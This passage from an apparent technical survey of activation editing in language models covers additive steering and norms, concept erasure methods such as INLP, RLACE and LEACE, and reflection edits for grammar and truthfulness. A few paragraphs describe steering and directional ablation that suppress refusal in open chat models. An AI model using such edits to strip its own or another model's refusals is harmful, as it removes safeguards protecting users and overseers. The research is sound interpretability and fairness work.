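Normalization passes on an activation's direction, so the angle between the edited activation and s is a better guide to the edit's effect than α. Let x = h·s, and let q be the length of the part of h perpendicular to s. After the addition, the cosine of the angle with s is

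(x + α) / √((x + α)² + q²)

The result therefore depends on where each activation starts. The table shows the effect of α = 10 on four activations, with s along the first axis. The last column shows the α each would need to reach a cosine of 0.5.

| Activation | Norm before and after | Cosine before and after | Turn | α for cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 and 14.1 | 0 and 0.71 | 45° | 5.8 |
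| (0, 40) | 40 and 41.2 | 0 and 0.24 | 14° | 23.1 |
| (−6, 8) | 10 and 8.9 | −0.6 and 0.45 | 63° | 10.6 |
| (6, 8) | 10 and 17.9 | 0.6 and 0.89 | 27° | −1.4 |

The first two activations differ only in length, and the longer one turns less than a third as far. The last one is already past the target and would need a small shift back, but additive steering pushes it further away.

How much this matters depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation norms vary far more between inputs in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt has an unusual norm. Scaling each steered activation back to its original length doesn't make the angles more even, and it made little difference in their tests. They also tested a version that computes a separate α for each token, as in the last column.

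Marshall and colleagues point out that the steering strength α alone does not determine what the model will do. On some inputs, the model's behavior even shifts in the wrong direction. Herbster and colleagues measured how far steered activations in Qwen3.6-27B ended up from their target. At the highest strengths, a uniform shift toward compassion left them about 100 units from the target, while gated edits left them almost on it.

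Adding a vector at every layer, re-estimated each time, does not fully correct even the average error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers as time steps and the remaining gap between class means as the error. Addition then works like a proportional controller, which makes each correction proportional to the current error. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove that some error remains if the layers keep introducing a disturbance. For example, if each edit halves the gap and each layer then adds 1, the gap settles at 2. A stronger correction reduces the remaining gap but makes the activations more likely to oscillate. Their alternative controller adds two terms, one that accumulates past errors and one that damps rapid changes.

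### How the vector reaches the output

Cheng and colleagues traced how steering vectors induce and suppress refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in predictions. When they kept the steered signal on only the most important 8–11% of connections and restored the unsteered signal on the rest, about 85% of the steering effect remained.

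Cheng and colleagues then blocked particular routes through which steering could affect the model. An attention head computes scores, which determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens, and values, which determine what it takes. To freeze the scores, they ran the model without steering at each generation step, stored the scores and inserted them into the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the steering vector's direct contribution, from the inputs to the values in one test and from the inputs to the MLPs in the other.

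| Blocked route | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | 8.8% |
| Attention values | 64% |
| Direct effect on values | 47% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 45% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. For example, freezing the values also removes changes that earlier attention heads and MLPs have passed on. The losses behind these averages vary widely between models and prompt sets, from 23% to 76% for the MLP route, but freezing the scores never caused a loss of more than 15%.

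The equations show how the vector can act without changing the scores. If s is present at every position, a head picks it up wherever it looks. The head's output then contains an extra term,

k (s ⊙ g) W_OV

where g is the list of scale factors from RMSNorm, W_OV is the head's combined value and output matrix, and k is a number that depends on the input. Each head therefore adds a vector whose direction is the same for every prompt. When Cheng and colleagues translated these vectors into the tokens they promote, many were words related to harm or prohibition, even in cases where the steering vector itself gave no recognizable words.

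The vector also enters the calculation of the attention scores, so they may change, and strong steering can disrupt attention enough to harm unrelated abilities. Cheng and colleagues tested only one behavior and one steering layer per model, so their finding that the scores play a small role may not hold for other concepts.

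## Projecting a concept out

Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the covariance between the activations and a concept's label unchanged, so a probe can still read the concept. Projection can bring that covariance to zero, but only if it removes the right direction. Choosing that direction has turned out to take more than training a probe and removing the direction it uses.

### Directional ablation

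Researchers often use directional ablation, h → h − (h·s)s, to test whether a behavior causally depends on the component along s. If it does, removing the component should change the behavior. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each model, one direction whose removal from the residual stream suppressed refusal. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablation leaves other refusal components in place.

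If projecting out a direction changes the model's behavior, that is evidence that the model relies on the direction, but other directions may still carry the concept. Someone who wants a hiring classifier to have no access to gender needs a stricter standard, which is that no predictor of some broad kind can recover gender from the edited vectors. Most of the methods below come from fairness research, and they defend against linear predictors.

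### Repeated projection: INLP

Consider activations (x₁, x₂) with mean zero, where each coordinate has variance 2 and the covariance between them is 1:

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The label y is 1 for half of the examples and 0 for the rest, and its covariance with the activations is c = (0.3, 0). The class means differ by (1.2, 0), by the formula in the previous section. The least-squares probe has weights Σ⁻¹c = (0.2, −0.1). As in the earlier probe example, the probe uses the second coordinate only to cancel noise in the first.

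Projecting out the probe's direction, which is proportional to (2, −1), does not fully erase the concept. The remaining component, along (1, 2), has a covariance with the label of 0.3/√5, or about 0.13, so a new probe can still do better than chance.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which deals with this by repeating the projection. The user trains a linear classifier, projects the data so that the classifier's output becomes constant, then trains another on the result, and continues until no linear classifier does better than guessing the majority class. In the example, the second round also removes the component along (1, 2), leaving nothing.

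Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, using words labeled as leaning male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before the edit, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP.

Many of INLP's rounds of projection may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out only the difference in means, which hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did. The single projection also changed fewer of the nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words, but INLP scored better on a test of biased word associations.

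### An adversarial search: RLACE

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats erasure as a game. One player chooses a projection that removes k dimensions, and the other chooses a linear predictor to recover the concept from what remains. The best projection maximizes the predictor's loss.

For linear regression, the paper proves that it is enough to remove one direction, the covariance c between the inputs and the label. In the example, c is (1, 0), and removing it gives (0, x₂). INLP starts from Σ⁻¹c instead, so it can remove more dimensions than necessary.

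Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found no such formula for classification. A direct search is also hard because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, so the set of permitted edits is not convex. Their method, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), searches over those averages too, alternating between improving the predictor and improving the matrix.

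One experiment compared RLACE with INLP on short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT, first reduced to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

| Edit | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

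INLP had to delete a third of the space to do what RLACE did with one dimension, and this made the profession classifier less accurate. The comparison also included BERT models trained against an adversary to remove gender information. The adversary's accuracy ended near chance, but a newly trained classifier recovered gender more than 99% of the time.

### What linear erasure requires

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the search with a theorem. They say that activations linearly guard a concept if no predictor of the form w·h + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. Their theorem states that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

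- every class has the same mean activation
- the covariance between activation and label is zero
- every linear predictor has the same average output for each class

The proof that equal class means are sufficient uses convexity. Within a class, the average loss is at least as large as the loss at the average prediction, and a linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, that prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor's loss is no lower than that of a constant predictor.

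For the other direction, take logistic loss and start from the best constant predictor, which gives every example the probability p, the share of examples with y = 1. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to w, at w = 0, is

E[(p − y)h] = −Cov(h, y)

If Cov(h, y) is not zero, moving w a small step along it lowers the loss, so a linear predictor achieves a lower loss than the constant predictor. Guardedness therefore requires zero covariance.

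An affine edit h → Ph + b changes the covariance c = Cov(h, y) to Pc, so it meets the condition and erases the concept exactly when Pc = 0. Directional ablation along the difference in means does this because c points in the same direction, but ablation along a probe's direction generally does not.

The condition restricts only what P removes, so many edits satisfy it. Orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point in a particular subspace, but another subspace may lie closer to the data.

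### LEACE: erasing with the least change

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that meets the condition with the smallest expected squared change. For a concept with two classes, the derivation is short. Assume that activations have mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, and let D = I − P, so that Dh is what the edit subtracts. The requirement Pc = 0 becomes Dc = c, and the aim is to minimize E‖Dh‖². The solution is

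D* = c wᵀ / (w·c), where w = Σ⁻¹c

This matrix satisfies D*c = c. Any other permitted matrix is D* + F for some F with Fc = 0. Expanding the expected squared change for D* + F gives E‖D*h‖², E‖Fh‖² and twice the cross term E[(D*h)·(Fh)], which is the trace of D*ΣFᵀ. But wᵀΣ = cᵀ, so

D*ΣFᵀ = c (Fc)ᵀ / (w·c) = 0

The cross term vanishes, so any nonzero Fh only adds to the change. The argument also works if the measure of change weights some coordinates more than others, so the same edit is optimal for all such measures.

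For activations with mean μ, the full formula is

h → h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·c)] c

LEACE measures the concept with w, the least-squares probe, and subtracts along c, which lies along the difference in means. An orthogonal projection uses one direction for both measuring and subtracting. The two edits agree, apart from the constant set by μ, when w and c are parallel, as they are when activations spread equally in every direction. Belrose and colleagues write the general version as three steps: rescale the activations so that they spread equally, project orthogonally, and undo the rescaling.

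In the example, w·c = 0.06, and LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂/2, 0).

| Edit | Result | Covariance with label | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | (0.3, 0) | 0 |
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | (0.06, 0.12) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4.0 |
| Orthogonal projection along c | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 2.0 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |

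Orthogonal projection discards x₁. LEACE replaces it with x₂/2, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. This restores no linear information about the concept, because x₂ has no covariance with the label. The discarded part of x₁ cannot be recovered after either edit. Subtracting twice as much gives a reflection, which has a similar optimality property.

LEACE minimizes the average change, but it can change individual activations more than orthogonal projection does. For example, orthogonal projection leaves the activation (0, 2) alone, but LEACE moves it to (1, 2), which makes it longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, the activation norms in some models grew until the computation failed. To prevent this, they mix LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. Any mixture of the two still satisfies Pc = 0.

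On BERT vectors for biographies, LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier to chance by removing one dimension, and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE. The accuracy of a profession classifier trained before the edit fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The gap is measured within each profession, so guardedness over the whole dataset need not close it.

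### Nonlinear predictors and later layers

A nonlinear predictor can still detect a concept when the mean activations with and without it are equal. Suppose that activations with the concept are at −1 or 1 along some direction, equally often, and those without it are at 0. Both means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, but the absolute value identifies it every time.

Even a simple threshold can partly separate two classes with equal means. Suppose one class is at 1 two thirds of the time and at −2 otherwise, and the other class has the same values with the signs flipped. Both means are again 0, but classifying by sign is right for two thirds of the examples. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the expected convex loss of a linear score, not the accuracy of a cutoff.

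Nonlinear classifiers can also recover an erased concept from real data. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still identified the gender lean of GloVe words with 85.0% accuracy. After RLACE, nonlinear classifiers scored above 90%. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues advise passing linearly erased vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

Someone editing activations in the middle of a language model cannot follow that advice, because the later layers are nonlinear. An MLP could compute the absolute value in the example above and write it to the residual stream, where a linear probe would find it. Belrose and colleagues also point out that erasing at several layers is difficult because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce, so erasers fitted to the unedited model may no longer match their inputs.

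In Belrose and colleagues' procedure, concept scrubbing, the user fits LEACE at the first layer, edits the activations there, runs them through to the next layer, fits the next eraser on the result, and so on through the layers. They tested this by erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer and measuring the prediction error in bits per byte of text.

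| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Orthogonal projection | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

The random projections removed the same number of dimensions, so losing that many dimensions does not by itself explain the damage. The orthogonal version had no offset for the mean, so the comparison does not show how much LEACE's choice of subspace helps. Part of speech is also a broad concept that matters for almost every word. Belrose and colleagues say that tests on narrower concepts and tests of behavior are still needed.

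They doubt that anyone can extend the guarantee to all nonlinear predictors without destroying other information, unless the process that generates the data is known in detail. In the worst case, an activation could contain a concept in encrypted form.

### Keeping a task while erasing a concept

LEACE keeps the average change small, but it takes no account of which information a user needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. If t is the label for a task the user cares about, the edit must satisfy

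P Cov(h, y) = 0 and P Cov(h, t) = Cov(h, t)

SPLINCE is the smallest change to the activations that removes their covariance with the concept and preserves their covariance with the task label. Such a change exists as long as the two covariances do not point along the same line.

In the running example, suppose the task label has covariance (0.3, 0.3) with the activations. LEACE would reduce this to (0.15, 0.3). SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which preserves the task covariance but raises the expected squared change from LEACE's 1.5 to 2.0. The increase can be much larger. If the task covariance were (0.6, 0.3), SPLINCE would send (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, x₂), with an expected squared change of 6.

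Holstege and colleagues prove that the choice between these erasers doesn't matter if the user then retrains a linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Orthogonal projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all keep x₂ and lose the rest of x₁, so a retrained classifier can compensate for any difference in how they write x₂ into the two coordinates. Activation editing keeps the rest of the model fixed, so the choice does matter there.

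To test that case, they edited the last layer of Llama models as the models completed sentences about people in various jobs. Each job had a stereotype score, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual gender score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". Each number below is the factor by which a one-point rise in a score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

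| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both edits removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the effect of facts. Although SPLINCE preserves a covariance, the effect of facts still changed, rising by half in Llama 2 and falling by almost a third in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where most steering takes place.

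Linear erasers can greatly reduce task accuracy when the concept and task overlap heavily. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared several erasers on four classification datasets, measuring accuracy on the group where it was lowest. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, this accuracy was 56.5% without an edit, 27.9% after INLP, and 13.7% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. On a dataset of social media posts, erasure raised this accuracy from 39.2% to about 50%.

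Pont and Garth then trained a transformation to reduce the overlap between concept and task before erasing anything. With this step, LEACE reached 74.5% on Waterbirds, so removing the concept does not inevitably produce the poor result seen without the step.

### Leakage within subgroups

The theorem covers a dataset as a whole. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender could be hidden across all biographies but still be readable within nurses' biographies. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that something like this must happen whenever the concept is associated with a task and the edited vectors keep a linear signal for that task.

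For example, suppose half of a set of activations have the concept, half have a positive task label, and the two agree for 80% of the activations. The table gives the average activation along one direction after an edit.

| | With the concept | Without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Task label positive | 5 | 8 |
| Task label negative | 0 | 3 |
| All examples | 4 | 4 |

The overall means are equal because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 both come to 4, so the concept is linearly guarded. But given the task label, the means still differ by 3 in each row.

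The general proof splits the covariance into a part within the task groups and a part between them:

Cov(h, y) = (1 − q)C₀ + qC₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here q is the share of examples with a positive task label. C₀ and C₁ are the covariances between activation and concept within the negative and positive groups, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of each group that have the concept, and m₀ and m₁ are the groups' mean activations. Global erasure sets the left side to zero. If the concept is more common in one group and the group means differ, the last term is not zero, so C₀ and C₁ cannot both be zero.

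This applies to SPLINCE too, because it keeps the task signal by design. It would also apply to a perfect nonlinear eraser, since He and colleagues prove a matching result for edits that make the activations fully independent of the concept.

They measured the leak in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung), and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which indicates past treatment. Among images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one. The scores below are the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

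| What the classifier predicts | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE version would have passed the usual checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. A classifier given only the edited vectors scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But within the diagnosis groups, a classifier could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771.

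Most of that leak was nonlinear (third row). Some of the linear part came from fitting the eraser on one sample and testing it on another. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they tested, a linear classifier given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups. The leak that the proof makes unavoidable was therefore present in this dataset, but small.

The loss in task performance was larger. LEACE cut the linear pneumothorax score by 0.176, and pneumothorax became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one. The toy example has the same pattern. Negative cases without the concept average 3. Positive cases average 8 without the concept but 5 with it, which is close to that negative average.

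Task-conditional LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes C₀ and C₁, at most two directions, and leaves the part of the covariance that comes from the task. It recovered about three quarters of the linear loss with almost the same leakage within groups. The tube is easier to predict when the diagnosis is unknown, because the diagnosis stays readable and helps predict it. This edit therefore suits a user who only wants to hide what the task label does not already reveal.

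He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, with four image models. After LEACE, classifiers kept 91.5–97.3% of their advantage over chance within task groups. The task-conditional version reduced the loss in task performance mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated. Across all pairs, most of which were weakly associated, the reduction did not reach the significance threshold they had set beforehand. The proof holds for vectors of any origin. However, both experiments used image models, so the size of the leak in a language model's activations has yet to be measured.

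## Reflecting activations across a hyperplane

Reflection moves each activation to its mirror image across the hyperplane where h·s = 0. This switches a concept to its opposite value, for example by replacing the signal for a singular subject with the signal for a plural one. Projecting out the concept instead shows how the model behaves without it.

Reflection supplies the opposite value along a direction, which makes it a sharper test than projection of whether a model relies on that direction. Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" and is right 95% of the time. If projection removes the information behind that choice, accuracy should fall to about 50%, but an edit that simply broke the model could have the same effect. A successful reflection should make the model consistently pick the wrong verb, bringing accuracy close to 0%, which random damage rarely does.

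### How edit strength changes the norm

To see what the β edit does to an activation's length, split h into (h·s)s and a remainder r that is perpendicular to s. The edit leaves r alone and multiplies the other part by 1 − β. Since the two parts are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖edited h‖² = ‖r‖² + (1 − β)²(h·s)² = ‖h‖² − (h·s)² + (1 − β)²(h·s)²

This is the earlier norm formula, written so that β appears only in the factor (1 − β)², which falls to 0 for projection and returns to 1 for reflection. The factor grows quickly beyond β = 2, and the table shows the effect on the activation (3, 4) when s lies along the first axis. The last column gives the second coordinate after RMSNorm, with the learned scale factors set to 1.

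| β | Edited activation | Norm | Second coordinate after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.13 |
| 1 (projection) | (0, 4) | 4 | 1.41 |
| 2 (reflection) | (−3, 4) | 5 | 1.13 |
| 3 | (−6, 4) | 7.2 | 0.78 |
| 5 | (−12, 4) | 12.6 | 0.45 |

At β = 5, the component along s has the opposite sign and four times its original size. The unrelated content in the second coordinate hasn't changed, but after normalization the next sublayer receives only 40% as much of it as before.

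### Activations that were already as wanted

Reflection applies the same formula to wanted and unwanted activations. Suppose honest activations have positive components along s and dishonest ones have negative components. Reflection changes a dishonest activation's component from −3 to 3, but it also changes an honest one's from 3 to −3. Additive steering toward honesty can push an honest activation too far in that direction, but it doesn't make the activation dishonest.

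A two-way swap is exactly what a researcher needs when every input should receive the opposite value, as in the "is" and "are" test. (Gaintseva and colleagues derive the affine edit that makes such a swap with the least change, and it becomes ordinary reflection when activations have zero mean and identity covariance.) Someone who wants to move a model toward one side needs a gate. The simplest gated version reflects an activation only if its component is negative, which amounts to replacing h·s with its absolute value:

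h → h + (|h·s| − h·s)s

Herbster and colleagues use a gated mirror edit to steer models toward honesty. Unlike plain reflection, the gated edit changes nothing when applied a second time.

The gate gives the user no control over how far an activation moves. Reflection shifts each one by twice its distance from the hyperplane, so a weakly dishonest activation becomes a weakly honest one. For example, if the cosine between h and s is −0.1, reflection turns h by only about 11°. Mistakes near the boundary therefore do little harm, but reflection may also have very little effect when most activations lie close to the hyperplane.

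### AlterRep and relative clauses

Early work on reflection came from linguistics. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep, a method for finding out how BERT uses grammar. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Suppose "is" is hidden in the sentence "The skater the officers love is happy". The hidden verb must agree with "skater" because the verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If an edit made BERT treat the verb as part of that clause, BERT should become more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

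Ravfogel and colleagues looked for where BERT encodes clause boundaries by running INLP, the repeated probing and projection described in the previous section, on words inside and outside relative clauses. Eight rounds produced eight perpendicular directions. All the training sentences had past-tense verbs, which have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so that the probes would be less likely to pick up grammatical number by accident.

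They then edited the activation of the hidden verb at a single layer. To make an "inside" version, AlterRep reverses the sign of any of the eight components that are negative, then multiplies all eight by a strength α, so a component c becomes α|c|. For an "outside" version, c becomes −α|c|. Because the directions are perpendicular, changing one component doesn't affect what the other seven probes measure, so all eight original probes will always place the edited activation on the chosen side.

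With α = 1, this is a gated reflection along each direction. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 in their main experiments, so a component of −1 or 1 became 4 in the "inside" version. In this report's notation, β was 5 for components that changed sign and −3 for the rest.

In the 12-layer version of BERT, the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Before any edit, BERT gave the wrong verb a probability of about 8%, counting only "is" and "are". The "inside" version raised this by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. The "outside" version lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but the probability was already too low to fall much further. In sentences where the unedited BERT preferred the wrong verb, the "outside" version lowered that verb's probability by up to 16 points.

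Several controls support the interpretation. Edits along random subspaces caused small changes, but not in the predicted pattern. Sentences without a relative clause, and sentences where both nouns had the same number, showed no significant change at α = 4. Errors rose in control sentences too at α = 8 and, to a lesser degree, at α = 6. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such strong edits may take activations too far from their normal distribution.

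A probe could identify words inside relative clauses more than 90% of the time in every layer after the embeddings, including layers where the edit did not have the predicted effect. High probe accuracy was a poor guide to where an edit would work. Even at the best layer, BERT still favored the correct verb on average after a rise of 14 points, so the edited directions influenced the choice of verb but did not control it.

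### Reversing subject and verb agreement

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) obtained a much larger effect by editing grammatical number itself. They used INLP to find directions that separate singular from plural subjects, then applied the β edit along all of them without a gate. At β = 1 the activation should carry no information about number, and at β = 2 or more it should encode the opposite number.

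Editing every token position at layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the correct verb from 91.7% to 15.4%, so it usually chose the incorrect one. Editing only the subject's position reduced accuracy to 57.5%.

These figures, including the 84.6%, come from β = 5 with eight directions, the strongest combination in a search over strengths of 2, 3 and 5 and over two, four and eight directions. At β = 5, each component ended up at −4 times its original value, well past its mirror image. Lower settings, including pure reflection (β = 2), produced a similar overall pattern but a smaller effect.

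One reason to overshoot is that it compensates for errors in the direction. In the earlier example of a direction that is off by an angle ε, a β edit multiplies the true component by

1 − β cos²ε

The sign reverses only if β cos²ε is greater than 1, so raising β from 2 (reflection) to 5 increases the largest tolerable error from 45° to about 63°. It also lengthens the activation, by about 32% if the eight directions together account for 5% of its squared norm.

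The edit also had to reach the positions that held the information. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. For sentences like this, editing that one position in any layer from the embeddings through layer 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Editing the subject, alone or together with "admires", had no effect on these sentences because BERT had spread the information to other positions.

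In layers 10 to 12, editing every position had no effect when the directions came from the subject's activations. When Hao and Linzen fitted new directions at the position of the hidden verb and edited there, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. The main results also held in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points. When a reflection fails, the model may still have a direction that the user looked for in the wrong place, and Hao and Linzen acknowledge that their method cannot prove a linear encoding is absent.

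To test for side effects, Hao and Linzen edited the activations of words that are neither nouns nor verbs and measured how well BERT predicted those words. Editing along the number directions had no effect on perplexity, while editing along a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average. They conclude that the number subspace encodes number selectively.

The two edits acted on subspaces of equal dimension but may have changed the activations by different amounts. Words without number may have almost no component along the number directions, in which case the number edit barely changed their activations. A random subspace may overlap with a component that all activations share. The number edit was harmless to these words either way, but the factor of 52.8 does not measure how much safer it is than a random edit of the same size.

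The random result also suggests that high strengths are risky. In the LEACE experiments, projecting out random directions at every layer barely damaged LLaMA and Pythia. Removing a random component therefore appears to be much less harmful than reversing it and making it four times as large, although the comparison is rough because the models and the numbers of dimensions were different.

### Householder pseudo-rotation, step by step

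Pham and Nguyen applied reflection to steering in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*. They had noticed that activations in the same layer have similar norms, and that a large additive shift disturbs this similarity. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) later measured the norms at the last token of each prompt in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The standard deviation was 2.5–7.3% of the layer's average norm.

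Pham and Nguyen's method, HPR, uses one hyperplane per layer and one predicted angle per activation. Ideally, it would rotate each undesirable activation onto a desirable counterpart, but a separate rotation matrix for every activation would take too much memory and computation. HPR has two parts to train and runs in three steps.

1. **Train a probe.** For each layer, a linear probe learns to separate activations in correct answers from activations in incorrect ones. It has no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction s.
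2. **Train an angle predictor.** A small neural network takes an activation and outputs an angle between 0° and 180°. For an activation from an incorrect answer, the target is the angle between it and the activation at the same token position in the paired correct answer. For an activation from a correct answer, the target is 0°.
3. **Apply the gate.** While the model runs, the probe classifies each activation. HPR leaves it alone if the probe puts it on the desirable side.
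4. **Reflect.** Otherwise, HPR computes the mirror image h′ = h − 2(h·s)s and the angle γ₂ between h and h′.
5. **Adjust the angle.** The network predicts an angle γ₁, and HPR replaces h with

ĥ = (sin γ₁ / sin γ₂) h′ + (sin(γ₂ − γ₁) / sin γ₂) h

The new vector has the same norm as h and lies in the plane of h and h′, at an angle of γ₁ from h. If γ₁ = γ₂, it is the reflection.

Suppose the positive side of the first axis is desirable, and h = (−3, 4). Its reflection is (3, 4), and γ₂ is about 74°.

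| Predicted angle γ₁ | Final vector |
|---|---|
| 0° | (−3, 4) |
| 30° | (−0.6, 5.0) |
| 74° | (3, 4) |
| 90° | (4, 3) |

At 30°, the final vector is still on the undesirable side, so a small predicted angle can undo the reflection's crossing of the hyperplane. In this example, γ₁ must be more than 37°, half of γ₂, for the vector to reach the desirable side.

The angle between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer is also an imperfect training target. It depends on much more than truthfulness, because the two answers to a question often contain different words at the same position.

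### Results on truthfulness

Pham and Nguyen tested HPR on half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, after training it on most of the others. Each question had several candidate answers. The table shows the percentage of questions for which Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the highest probability to the correct answer.

| Edit | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
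| None | 29.58 | 36.43 | 54.28 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 29.10 | 38.63 | 54.77 |
| Inference-time intervention | 33.74 | 39.85 | – |
| Predicted difference vector | 33.74 | 29.34 | 50.61 |
| Reflection alone | 30.07 | 35.94 | 53.79 |
| Full HPR | 51.83 | 52.32 | 55.01 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Inference-time intervention adds a vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. The "predicted difference vector" comes from a neural network that takes each activation as input and predicts what to add to it.

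With about 409 test questions, one question is roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Reflection alone produced a net two more correct answers in Llama 2 and two fewer in each of Llama 3 and Mistral. The full method raised Llama 2's score by 22 points and Llama 3's by 16. In Mistral it added only three correct answers, or about 0.7 points, which is well within the standard error of about 2.5 points.

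Mistral improved more clearly on the version of the test with several correct answers per question, where its score rose from 67.45% to 72.14%. The Llama scores rose from 43.00% to 70.95% and from 50.73% to 71.70%. With reflection alone, every model again scored within one point of its unedited version.

Pham and Nguyen also measured the percentage of test questions on which each edit to Llama 2 changed the answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

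| Edit | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, α = 15 | 6.36 | 2.20 | 33.74 |
| Inference-time intervention, α = 200 | 14.18 | 20.05 | 23.72 |
| Full HPR | 28.85 | 6.60 | 51.83 |

HPR corrected 41% of the answers that Llama 2 had originally got wrong, but it also made 22% of the right ones wrong. Inference-time intervention changed fewer answers at α = 15, correcting 9% of the wrong ones and spoiling 7% of the right ones, and did more harm than good at α = 200.

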